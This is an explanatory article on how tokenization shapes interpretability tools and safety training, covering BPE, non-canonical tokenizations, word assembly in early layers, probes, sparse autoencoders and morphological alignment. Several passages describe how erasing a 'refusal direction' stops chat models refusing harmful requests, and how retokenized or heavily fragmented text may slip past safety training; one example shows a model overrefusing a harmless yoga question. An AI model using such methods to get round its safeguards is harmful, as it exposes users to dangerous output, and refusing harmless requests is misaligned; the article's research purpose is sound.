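# How tokenization creates blind spots in interpretability and safety training

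## How text becomes tokens, and what reads them

A separate program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a language model works on. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary and can be a word, part of a word, a character, or some of the bytes that encode a character. Every token has an ID number, and the model receives only the sequence of IDs. Developers choose the vocabulary before they train the model and rarely change it afterwards, so the model learns everything it knows about language from text split in one particular way.

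Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out which concepts they represent, and they want tools that find a concept however the word is spelled. Safety training teaches a model, among other things, to decline harmful requests, and developers want the model to decline the same request in any script. But the tools and the training both operate on token sequences, and the same word can reach the model as one token, five tokens, or a string of raw bytes.

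### Building a vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it from a 1994 data-compression algorithm so that a translation system with a fixed vocabulary could handle words that were not in its training data. BPE starts with single characters as its tokens. It counts the pairs of neighbouring tokens within each word of a corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats.

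Their paper includes a toy corpus small enough to work by hand: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Without the end-of-word marker that they add, the first four merges are these:

| Merge | Winning pair | Count | New token | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
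| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

The algorithm is greedy. Before the first merge the pair w + e stood at 8, one short of winning, but six of those eight came from "newest", where the e now belongs to "es". The pair drops to 2 and the procedure never reconsiders. (In the first round s + t also stood at 9; the published code breaks ties by taking whichever pair it met first.)

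To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Lowest" does not occur in the corpus, but the four merges turn it into low + est. A linguist would split the word in the same place, but the match is luck, because BPE chooses merges by frequency, without using grammar. It also splits "west" into w + est, with the same final token as the superlatives.

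The vocabulary now has ten characters and four merges, fourteen entries in all. Two of the merges, "es" and "lo", no longer appear in the encoded corpus because every occurrence is now part of "est" or "low". Sennrich and colleagues found the same thing in real data, where "safeguar" appeared only inside "safeguard". Such leftovers are one source of under-trained tokens, entries that hardly appeared in a model's training data.

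Real vocabularies are much larger. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 entries. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with vocabularies of between about 32,000 and 262,000 entries.

### Bytes, fallback and spaces

Starting from characters works for English but causes problems elsewhere because there are so many characters. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the GPT-2 paper, reports that covering all of Unicode would require more than 130,000 entries before the first merge. GPT-2 instead uses byte-level BPE, which starts from bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text, and so needs only 256 base entries.

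UTF-8, the standard scheme for writing characters as bytes, uses one to four bytes per character, as described in *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025). An English letter takes one byte, a Serbian Cyrillic letter two, and a letter of Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Sanskrit, three. A byte-level tokenizer can therefore encode any text, but it can also split a character. In the paper's example, the first letter of the Rigveda, OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer puts the letter's first two bytes in one token and the third in another, and the first token doesn't correspond to a character in any script.

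Other tokenizers use whole characters as their base and switch to bytes, one token each, when a character is missing from the vocabulary. This is called byte fallback, and according to *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), most popular language models have it.

The fragmentation rate is the average number of tokens per word in a language, and it rises as a tokenizer resorts to small pieces more often. *Efficiency Measured in English* (Pramod, 2026) calls this rate fertility and measures it for TinyLlama, a small open model that uses the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2. Words in Latin script averaged 1.34 tokens, while words in Kannada, a script of southern India, averaged 22.60. The vocabulary contained no characters from Odia, another Indian script, and Odia's rate of 18.02 was just under the 18.1 that pure byte encoding would give. TinyLlama's context window, the most text it can take in at once, is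 2,048 tokens, which holds about 1,528 words in Latin script or 91 in Kannada. The software doesn't flag any of this, because byte fallback never produces an error or an "unknown" marker.

A low number of tokens per word can be misleading. mBERT, an older multilingual model, scored 1.10 on Odia in the same comparison, but 87.9% of its tokens were "unknown" markers that throw the word away. The script itself doesn't force a high rate either, since MuRIL, whose developers built its vocabulary for Indian languages, encodes Kannada at 1.75 tokens per word. Pramod measured only tokenizers and did not test how much worse TinyLlama performs on the fragmented scripts.

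In most modern vocabularies, a space belongs to the token that follows it. Radford and colleagues found that plain BPE wasted vocabulary entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". They forbade merges between letters and punctuation but made an exception for the space, which improved compression. As a result, "dog" at the start of a line and " dog" in mid-sentence are normally separate entries with different IDs.

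Capitals cause a similar doubling. Firestone and colleagues show that the tokenizer of Qwen3, a Chinese open model, splits the Serbian phrase "Град градила" ("the city was built") into five tokens: Г, рад, г with a space before it, рад again, and ила. In both words, it separates the first letter from рад, which happens to be the Serbian word for "work".

### One text, many token sequences

*The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) describes a tokenizer as a pair of functions, an encoder that maps text to tokens and a decoder that maps tokens back to text. In a well-behaved tokenizer, encoding a text and then decoding it returns the original. Decoding a token sequence and then encoding the result may return a different sequence, because many sequences can decode to the same text and the encoder returns only one of them.

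Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write the full set of valid tokenizations of a text x as

T(x) = { t ∈ V* : decode(t) = x }

where V is the vocabulary and V* is the set of all finite sequences of its entries. The sequence that the tokenizer itself produces is the canonical tokenization. Every other member of T(x) is non-canonical, and replacing the canonical sequence with one of them is retokenization. The text stays the same to the last byte.

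T(x) grows quickly with the length of the string. A string of five letters has four gaps between letters, and a segmentation may or may not cut at each one. If every substring is in the vocabulary, there are 2^4 = 16 segmentations, or 2^(n−1) for n letters. Real vocabularies lack many substrings, so the true number is usually smaller. Under the fourteen-entry vocabulary above, "lowest" has nine tokenizations out of a possible 32, because there are three ways to build "low", three ways to build "est", and no token that bridges the two. Even so, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted more than 10^267 tokenizations of their own abstract under the Llama 2 vocabulary. The word "Tokens" had 52. That is more than the 32 that six letters allow, probably because Llama 2's tokenizer puts a space marker in front of the text, which makes seven symbols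 and raises the maximum to 64.

A leading space increases the number of ways to split a word into tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of " cat", which can be one token, two tokens (a space and "cat") or three (a space, "c" and "at").

A token sequence is canonical if decoding it and encoding the result returns the same sequence. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to GPT-2's tokenizer. The pair t + he (IDs 83 and 258) comes back as the single token "the" (ID 1169), so the pair is non-canonical. The order of the merges determines which sequence is canonical, so it is not always the shortest or most natural one. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer encodes the made-up word "Thinging" as three tokens, T + hing + ing, even though it could be two, Th + inging.

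Developers encode the whole training corpus with the tokenizer, so a model is normally trained only on canonical sequences. As Vieira and colleagues point out, a non-canonical sequence will never appear in such a corpus, however large it is. Its pieces may still be common in the training data, as "t" and "he" are, but the model has not been trained on that combination. A few developers do train on randomly varied segmentations to make the model less sensitive to them.

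### From token to residual stream

The models are transformers, which begin by looking up each token's ID in a learned table. The ID selects one row, a list of numbers that serves as the token's embedding. In the smallest GPT-2, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. The rows do not contain the tokens' spelling. "dog" and " dog" start out as separate rows, and any resemblance between those rows comes from training.

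The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Write xᵢ for this vector at position i. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified, a layer makes two additions:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

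The first term, attention, copies information into position i from that position and earlier ones. The second term, the feed-forward layer (MLP, for multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into a probability for every possible next token.

When a tokenizer splits "lowest" into "low" and "est", each piece starts with its own vector, and only attention can combine them. Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the first position that can represent the whole word is that of its last piece. Researchers call this assembly of pieces into a word detokenization. Anyone who looks for the concept at the wrong position, or in a layer before the assembly has finished, will miss it even if the model handles the word well.

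### Probes, sparse autoencoders and the refusal direction

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. A common version takes the residual-stream vector x at a chosen layer and position and computes p = σ(w·x + b), where w and b are learned and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. High accuracy means that the information is present and easy to extract, but it does not prove that the model uses it. In practice, probes are nearly always trained on activations from canonically tokenized text. To test whether a probe also works on other tokenizations, a researcher has to keep its weights fixed, because refitting it on the new inputs could hide a failure. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) fits one probe for refusal and one for topic on canonically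 tokenized prompts, then applies both unchanged to other segmentations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. The encoder works out how strongly each feature is active, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f is usually many times longer than x. In the basic form, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises the gap between x and x̂, and the second penalises activity in f, with a strength set by λ, which keeps most entries of f at zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature, one direction in the model's activation space, and researchers hope that it stands for one concept. They usually name it by reading the passages on which it is most active. An SAE processes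 the vector at one token position at a time, so researchers have to check case by case whether a feature follows the word or only the token.

The refusal direction is a direction in activation space whose presence makes a model decline a request. Arditi and colleagues found it in 2024 by subtraction. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model, averaged the residual-stream vectors of each group at a given layer and position, and took the difference:

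r = mean(x on harmful instructions) − mean(x on harmless instructions)

This gave one candidate direction for every layer and position, and they kept the one that worked best on held-out instructions. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one of Google's Gemma models declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

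Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) cites 2025 findings that families of directions can each control refusal, and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, with the safety-related ones closer together. The 2024 direction is still useful for measuring refusal, though it may not fully explain it.

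In the original method, Arditi and colleagues read the direction at the positions after the user's instruction, where the chat format always inserts the same few tokens. Retokenizing the instruction doesn't change those tokens, so it can affect the vectors there only through attention. The researchers also scored a reply as a refusal if it contained stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and used a separate classifier for harmful content. A list of English phrases will miss a refusal in Serbian, which would make the measurement itself depend on surface form.

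### What counts as a blind spot

A blind spot is a case where a tool or a trained behavior fails on text it should cover because it depends on the token sequence or surface form. For example, if a model refuses a request in English but understands and complies with the same request in Kannada, its safety training has a blind spot. Whether the tokenizer caused it is a separate question. A model that answers badly in Kannada because it was trained on little Kannada text is weak in the language, which is not a blind spot in this sense.

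Three questions apply to every case. At which positions and in which layers is the concept represented, and does that change when the tokens change? Would a tool built on ordinary canonical text find it there? Does safety behavior carry over to the altered input?

How strongly a result points to the tokenizer as the cause depends on what the experimenter varied. Two members of the same T(x) differ only in how the text is segmented, so any difference in behavior must come from the segmentation. Changing the spelling also changes the text. Changing the language changes nearly everything at once, including how much training text and safety training the model had in that language, and languages with high fragmentation rates tend to have too little of both.

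## How models rebuild words from pieces

Models assemble word pieces into words, a process called detokenization, mostly in the first few layers. The combined meaning usually ends up at the position of the last piece.

The term comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*. At the AI company Anthropic, they trained models with a modified feed-forward layer that made individual neurons easier to interpret, then looked at the text that activated each neuron most. Many neurons in the early layers responded to words that span several tokens. One fired on the last token of "Trending", which the tokenizer had split into Trend + ing. Some neurons in the late layers did the reverse. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, which helped the model write "stragglers" piece by piece. They called this picture very preliminary and had looked at most neurons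 only briefly.

### Reading a word at its last token

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested the idea mainly in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has 32 layers. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four tokens and made an equal number of nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. They then used a simple classifier to distinguish words from nonwords based on the vector at the last token. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers and reached 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last token of the longer words, accuracy was only 61%, so most of the signal appears once the word is complete.

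The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find out which word a vector stands for. They took the vector at a word's last token and inserted it where the word would go in a new prompt asking the model to repeat a word. If the model wrote out the original word, that vector alone contained enough information to identify it. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 worked for 64% of the words. Most words became readable after 3 to 5 layers, though some took as many as 15, and 22.6% were not readable at any layer.

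Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these missing words may not be in the model's "inner lexicon". But the test is strict, because the model has to reproduce a word's exact spelling from one vector, of a kind it never received as input during training. A word could fail even if its meaning is present at that position. The 22.6% is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on the share of words this model fails to assemble than to the actual share.

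The depth at which a word becomes readable also depends on the method. Another experiment randomly split words that Llama 2 stores as one token, such as "cats" into ca + ts, and then found the embedding table entry closest to the last piece's vector. That entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases at layer 15, well after the Patchscopes results had peaked, and 93.2% of the words were the closest entry at some layer. Even when a typo caused the split, the correctly spelled word was the closest entry at some layer in 66% of cases.

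Even when a rebuilt word can be read from a model's internal states, the model may not use it. To test this, researchers split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals, which it got right 88% of the time. They then removed the feed-forward outputs that matched the country's name, which occurred in about 5% of layers, and accuracy fell to 41%. Removing the same number of feed-forward outputs at random reduced accuracy to 74%. This suggests that the model relies on the rebuilt word, at least for this kind of question.

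### What happens to the pieces

Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into n + ort + he + astern, and none of these pieces means "north" or "east". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied what happens to such pieces once the model combines them. They trained probes on two Llama models to identify, from the vector at one position, the token there or one of its neighbours. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the first few layers at the last token of a multi-token word or name, with no such drop at other positions. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon become less able to identify either "Star" or "Wars" from the vector at "Wars", probably because the model overwrites the tokens with a representation of the films.

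They also tried to use this erasure to detect which words a model had assembled. They scored each sequence of tokens by how much information about its tokens disappeared between layers 1 and 9, then listed the sequences with high scores. On 500 Wikipedia articles, the method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. But it found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in those articles, and for Llama 3 only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names. Erasure is clear on average but too unreliable to show whether a model has assembled any particular word.

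None of this explains how attention picks out the pieces that belong together. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found part of the answer in the weights of the smallest GPT-2, without running the model on any text. Each layer has several attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism with their own weights. For each of the 12 heads in the first layer, they calculated how strongly one token attracts attention from another:

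affinity(i, j) = eᵢ W eⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ)

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of the current token and an earlier one, W combines the head's query and key weights, and the σ terms come from the normalisation step before attention. The researchers set the current token to "iens" and scored all 50,257 vocabulary entries as the earlier token. In head 7, the two highest-scoring tokens were " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The same head links " Jackson" to " Peter" and " Michael".

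To test this more widely, they compared the scores with counts of neighbouring tokens in web text. Head 7 reached an average AUROC of 0.88. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A different part of the weights, which depends only on position, favours nearby tokens. Together, the two parts direct attention to tokens that are both related and close. They don't explain how the model attends less to the previous token when it belongs to a different word. The method also relies on details of GPT-2's design that newer models such as Llama 3 lack.

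### Two stages in one layer

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, give the most detailed account so far. They use English words that the tokenizer stores as a single token and split them artificially, so that the intact word provides a reference. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between two residual-stream vectors:

canonicity = cos(h_split, h_word)

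The first vector comes from the last piece of the split word and the second from the single token, both at layer 30 of Llama 2. (Layer numbers start at zero, so layer 30 is the second-to-last and "layer 1" below is the model's second layer.) A value close to 1 means that the model has rebuilt the word.

Canonicity tracks the model's behavior well. Among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

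Whether a model rebuilds the word "advanced" depends on how the word is split. Split as ad + vanced, it leads to almost the same predictions as the intact word, such as "technology". Split as advance + d, it leads to "raft" and "iet", as if the d were the start of "draft" or "diet". Similarly, the model rebuilds "shown" from sh + own (0.96) but not from show + n (0.29), even though show + n is the grammatical split. The letters are the same in both splits of each word, so the segmentation alone causes the difference. A probe for "advanced" at the final d of advance + d would probably miss it.

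To find out which part of the model makes the difference, they built pairs of split words that share one piece, with one word high in canonicity and the other low.

| Shared piece | Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or | 0.91 | err + or | 0.48 | 6,409 |
| First | fo + lder | 0.94 | fo + od | 0.51 | 6,254 |

They then used activation patching, which copies part of one run of a model into another. For "poor" and "error", it works like this:

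1. Run the model on po + or and save the vector that attention in layer 1 adds at the second piece.
2. Run the model on err + or, but replace the corresponding vector with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the run continue as normal, and measure how similar the layer-30 vector is to the one for the intact word "poor".

The result is the percentage of the gap that the patch closed. At 0% the patch had no effect, and at 100% the "error" run ended up as close to "poor" as the po + or run did. Averaged over the pairs that share a last piece, the patch raised the similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, while the successful splits reached 0.91, so the patch closed (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53% of the gap.

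When the pairs share their first piece, the same patch closes only 1% of the gap. This makes sense because attention brings over information about "fo" in both runs and adds nearly the same vector each time. Patching the output of the feed-forward layer in layer 1 closes 53% instead. So attention seems to carry information about the earlier piece to the last position, where the feed-forward layer then combines it with the last piece.

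Two controls support this reading. When the patched attention vector came from an unrelated word, it closed only 8% of the gap. The same patch on ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", where there is nothing to assemble, closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. The attention patch also increased how often the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact source word, from 3.5% to 27.6% of the time.

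The best single patch still leaves almost half of the gap, so layer 1 explains only part of the effect. Switching off layer 1's feed-forward output in successful splits lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and doing the same in layer 0 causes a similar drop.

The two groups also disagree about what the feed-forward layers do. Kaplan and colleagues think that these layers retrieve the word from a "soft" lexicon, which combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. Busigin and Pinter argue against retrieval, which they take to mean looking up separate entries. When they scaled the feed-forward output in layer 1 from zero to its normal strength, canonicity rose smoothly. This argument seems weaker than the patching results, because scaling a finished output will often have a gradual effect, however the layer produced it.

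### Longer words and other models

Models need more layers to rebuild words split into more pieces, but not many more. Busigin and Pinter replaced the whole residual-stream vector at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer at which this closed at least 80% of the gap. In Llama 2, that was layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle positions help by passing information along. When the researchers corrupted all of them at once, canonicity at the last piece fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words.

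All twelve models tested showed the same two stages, but the depth of these stages varied with positional encoding, the method a model uses to track token order. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for every position in the text. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which Llama 2 uses, builds the distance between two tokens into the attention calculation. ALiBi, a third method, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance.

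| Positional encoding | Models | Gap closed by layer 1 | Layer that reaches 80%, two pieces | Layer that reaches 80%, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | GPT-J 6B, Pythia (three sizes), Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B | 52–83% | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM 7B | 51% | 5 | 17 |
| Learned positions | OPT (two sizes), GPT-Neo 1.3B, GPT-2 (two sizes) | 2–26% | 5–10 | 11–17 |

With only twelve models, something else could explain the pattern. The most useful comparison is between GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share a tokenizer and a training corpus. GPT-J, which has rotary encoding, reaches 80% at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which has learned positions, takes until layer 5. GPT-J is also more than four times larger, but size is an unlikely explanation, since the larger OPT model has 6.7 billion parameters and takes until layer 10. Busigin and Pinter suspect, but haven't tested, that relative distance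 lets a head find the previous token in one step, whereas a model with learned positions first has to work out which token that is.

If models rebuild words mostly in their early layers, the vectors in those layers should indicate whether a word will be rebuilt correctly. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged the early-layer vectors in each group, and used the difference between the averages as a probe. The refusal direction is computed with the same kind of subtraction.

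At layer 2 of Llama 2, this probe predicted success at layer 30 with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. These scores somewhat overstate how well the probe works, because the test excluded the middle 60% of words, which are the hardest to classify. A Llama 2 probe fitted only on isolated words still reached 0.91 on new words in sentences, but such probes become less accurate in deeper layers, where the vector contains more information about the surrounding text.

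### Starting from single characters

The most extreme way to split a word is into single letters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models questions split this way. At every layer, they compared the vector at each letter with the embedding table and kept the five closest entries. A layer's recovery score is the percentage of the question's canonical tokens that appear in these lists. At the best layer, Gemma 2 9B recovered about 96% of them, Llama 3.2 3B between 56% and 71%, and Qwen2.5 7B between 51% and 55%, depending on the set of questions.

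The score is generous because it counts a token as recovered even if it turns up at a letter in a different word. When Yang and colleagues counted only matches at a token's own letters, the scores fell slightly and the pattern stayed the same. Longer tokens were harder to recover, especially for Qwen, which recovered 86% of two-letter tokens but only 39% of those with five or more letters.

They also tested whether the models rely on the recovered words. Starting at a chosen layer, they removed the part of each letter's vector that pointed towards the word it belonged to. Accuracy fell substantially when they started in the early layers and hardly at all when they started in the late ones. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in the early layers, yet removing those caused most of the drop in accuracy.

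Attention between the letters of a word also matters. Given "What is the capital of France?" letter by letter, a model assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. Blocking attention between the letters of "France" lowered that probability to 0.18, just ahead of "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model's top answers were still capital cities, but it had lost most of the information about which country the question named.

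However, the recovery score is a poor guide to how well different models handle spelled-out text. Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama on all four sets of questions but lost far less accuracy. Perhaps Qwen represents words in a form that this comparison misses. Within one family of models, though, larger models both recover more words in their early layers and handle spelled-out text better.

### Other languages and words that are always split

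Nearly all of this evidence is about English. The patching experiments are also limited to words that have a single-token version, because measuring canonicity requires comparing against that version. Rare words, technical terms and many names don't have one, and these are the words that tokenizers split in practice. Busigin and Pinter say they cannot tell whether the same two stages apply to these words. The Patchscopes results cover such words, but they show only that the word is readable, not how the model built it.

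There is some evidence that models also rebuild words in languages other than English. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to fourteen languages, mainly with a Qwen3 model, and found that models tend to build words up from the left. For "Layla", split into L + ay + la, Patchscopes recovered "Lay" at the second piece in the first layer and the full name at the last piece in the fifth. The same progression appeared in several languages, including Gujarati, which has its own script and much less training text than English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also describes early layers that assemble split words, and reports that finetuning improved this assembly in Arabic and German but increased fragmentation in Chinese. Nobody has yet shown that the process works equally well in heavily fragmented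 languages.

### Where to place a probe

For a concept expressed by one word, the best place to start looking is the word's last token, in the middle layers. In Llama 2 7B, words and nonwords were easiest to tell apart between layers 6 and 20. In earlier layers, the model may still be combining the pieces, and towards the end the vector turns into a prediction of the next token. For models with learned positions, or words in many pieces, it makes sense to start in later layers.

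The right position to probe also depends on how the tokenizer splits the word. A probe that always reads the first token of a word works if "lowest" is one token, but it reads only "low" if the tokenizer splits the word into "low" and "est". It is safer to use the characters to find where each word ends, and to repeat this for every version of the text.

Even the vector at a name's last token doesn't contain everything. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained models to write out a name from that vector. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly from the vector alone, and one of them reached 93% when it was also given the original sentence. A model doesn't need to store the full spelling at the last token if it can copy it from earlier tokens. A name's frequency in the training data mattered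 more than its number of tokens, so a probe may fail on a rare name for reasons that have little to do with the tokenizer. Averaging the vectors of all the name's tokens can help.

For a whole passage, the last token is a weaker choice. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of reducing a passage's token vectors to a single vector, using 17 concepts and three models. Reading only the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.780 for the best method. The gap is small partly because some concepts are easy to detect with any method. On six concepts of medium difficulty, the best method beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Results also varied more from model to model with the last token than with a plain average over all tokens.

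## Cutting words at meaningful boundaries

Many researchers argue that a tokenizer should split words into morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning. "Books" has two, "book" and the plural "-s". There is only weak evidence that such splits improve language models, and hardly any on whether they make a model's internal representations easier to read.

Cutting words at meaningful boundaries matters most for agglutinative languages such as Turkish, Finnish and Telugu, which build long words by adding a series of suffixes, each usually with one grammatical meaning. In fusional languages such as Spanish and Russian, a single ending often carries several meanings, so words have fewer parts.

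### Precision and recall for a Turkish word

The Turkish word "kitaplarımızda" means "in our books". Its morphemes are kitap ("book"), lar (plural), ımız ("our") and da ("in"), so the correct cuts come after the 5th, 8th and 12th letters. Two measures compare these with the cuts a tokenizer makes:

boundary precision = correct cuts / all cuts the tokenizer made

boundary recall = correct cuts / all morpheme boundaries in the word

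| Segmentation | Cuts after letter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitap + lar + ımız + da | 5, 8, 12 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
| ki + tap + lar + ımız + da | 2, 5, 8, 12 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 = 1 |
| kitaplar + ımızda | 8 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 14 single letters | 1 to 13 | 3/13 = 0.23 | 3/3 = 1 |

Recall alone is misleading because a tokenizer that cuts everywhere, as in the last row, never misses a boundary. Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.86 for the second row, 0.50 for the third and 0.38 for the last.

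The word and its first two segmentations come from *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026), which also counts the end of the word as a correct cut. This raises the precision of the second row to 0.8 and gives a precision of 1 to a tokenizer that leaves every word whole. Other studies don't count the end of the word, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### The case for alignment

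Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) set out the main argument in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*. A model has no direct access to the letters inside a token. If a morpheme's letters are spread over several tokens, the embeddings may not show that the morpheme is there, and the model may miss its meaning. Mistakes can also cascade in long words. The split kitapl + arım + ızda cuts through the suffixes for the plural and "our", so the model has to work out three suffixes from pieces that match none of them.

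Another argument for cutting words at meaningful boundaries is that it helps with rare words. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy, 2025) points out that languages like Telugu have so many forms of each word that a model rarely sees most of them. Separating the stem from its suffixes lets the model reuse what it has learned about each. The drawback is that the model then has to combine the pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the tradeoff with "dogs", which can be split into dog + s to reuse the token "dog", or kept as a single token that needs no combining but that the model has to learn separately.

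*Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) lists thirteen earlier studies that link tokens that align with morphemes to better performance, and several others that found little or no benefit. These studies used different languages, models and tasks, so it is hard to tell why they disagree. Cutting a word in the wrong place may do little harm, because models rebuild many words from arbitrary pieces in their first few layers.

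### Seventy languages

Arnett and colleagues extended an alignment score called MorphScore from 22 languages to 70. They worked out the correct split by comparing each word with its dictionary form, so "launched" and "launch" give launch + ed. They scored the tokenizers of five model families. XGLM, a multilingual model, had the highest precision at 0.23, and the other four were between 0.11 and 0.13. Llama 2 had the highest recall at 0.56, probably because it breaks words in many scripts into very small pieces.

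Next, they compared these scores with published results for models that use the tokenizers, on seven tasks including subject-verb agreement. Alignment explained very little of the variation in performance, with an R² of 0.024 for recall and 0.005 for precision, where 1 would mean a perfect fit. The correlation was slightly negative, so better alignment went with slightly worse performance.

This doesn't show that alignment does harm, because recall rises when a tokenizer cuts words into tiny pieces, and tokenizers tend to do this in languages with little training data, where models perform worse anyway. Arnett and colleagues included each language's share of the training data in their analysis, but had only estimates of it for the Llama and Gemma models. They say their results are not conclusive.

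The 70 languages also don't include Arabic or Hebrew, where many words don't divide into a stem and endings. The Arabic words kataba ("he wrote") and kātib ("writer") share the root k-t-b but have different vowels between its consonants, so no way of cutting either string gives the root its own token.

### Problems with the measurement

The first version of MorphScore measured only recall, and only for the boundary between the stem and its suffixes. Poelman and colleagues illustrate this limitation with the Turkish word "arabaları" (araba + lar + ı, a form of "cars"). The split araba + ları gets the full score of 1 and arabalar + ı gets 0, although each matches one of the word's two boundaries.

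The 70-language version adds precision and allows for prefixes, but it still treats a chain of suffixes as one piece. It would count kitap + larımızda as the correct split of "kitaplarımızda", so the perfect split in the first row of the table would have a precision of 1/3, because two of its three cuts count as errors. The score therefore penalises full alignment in agglutinative languages, where alignment should matter most. This weakens the 70-language result, especially for precision.

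Tokenizers tend to miss the same boundaries that MorphScore ignores. Poelman and colleagues tested 13 languages, each with its own tokenizer, on words of at least three morphemes. In English, the tokenizer split words at 86% of the boundaries between stem and suffix but only 45% of the others. In Finnish, the figures were 37% and 20%. The same pattern held in ten of the 13 languages.

The reference splits used to score tokenizers can be unreliable too. *Evaluating Morphological Plausibility of Subword Tokenization via Statistical Alignment with Morpho-Syntactic Features* (Stephen and Libovický, 2026) gives the example of the German word "Wolkenkratzer" ("skyscraper"), which one database splits into Wolke + n + kratz + er and another doesn't split at all. A tokenizer's score for this word depends on which database the researcher picks.

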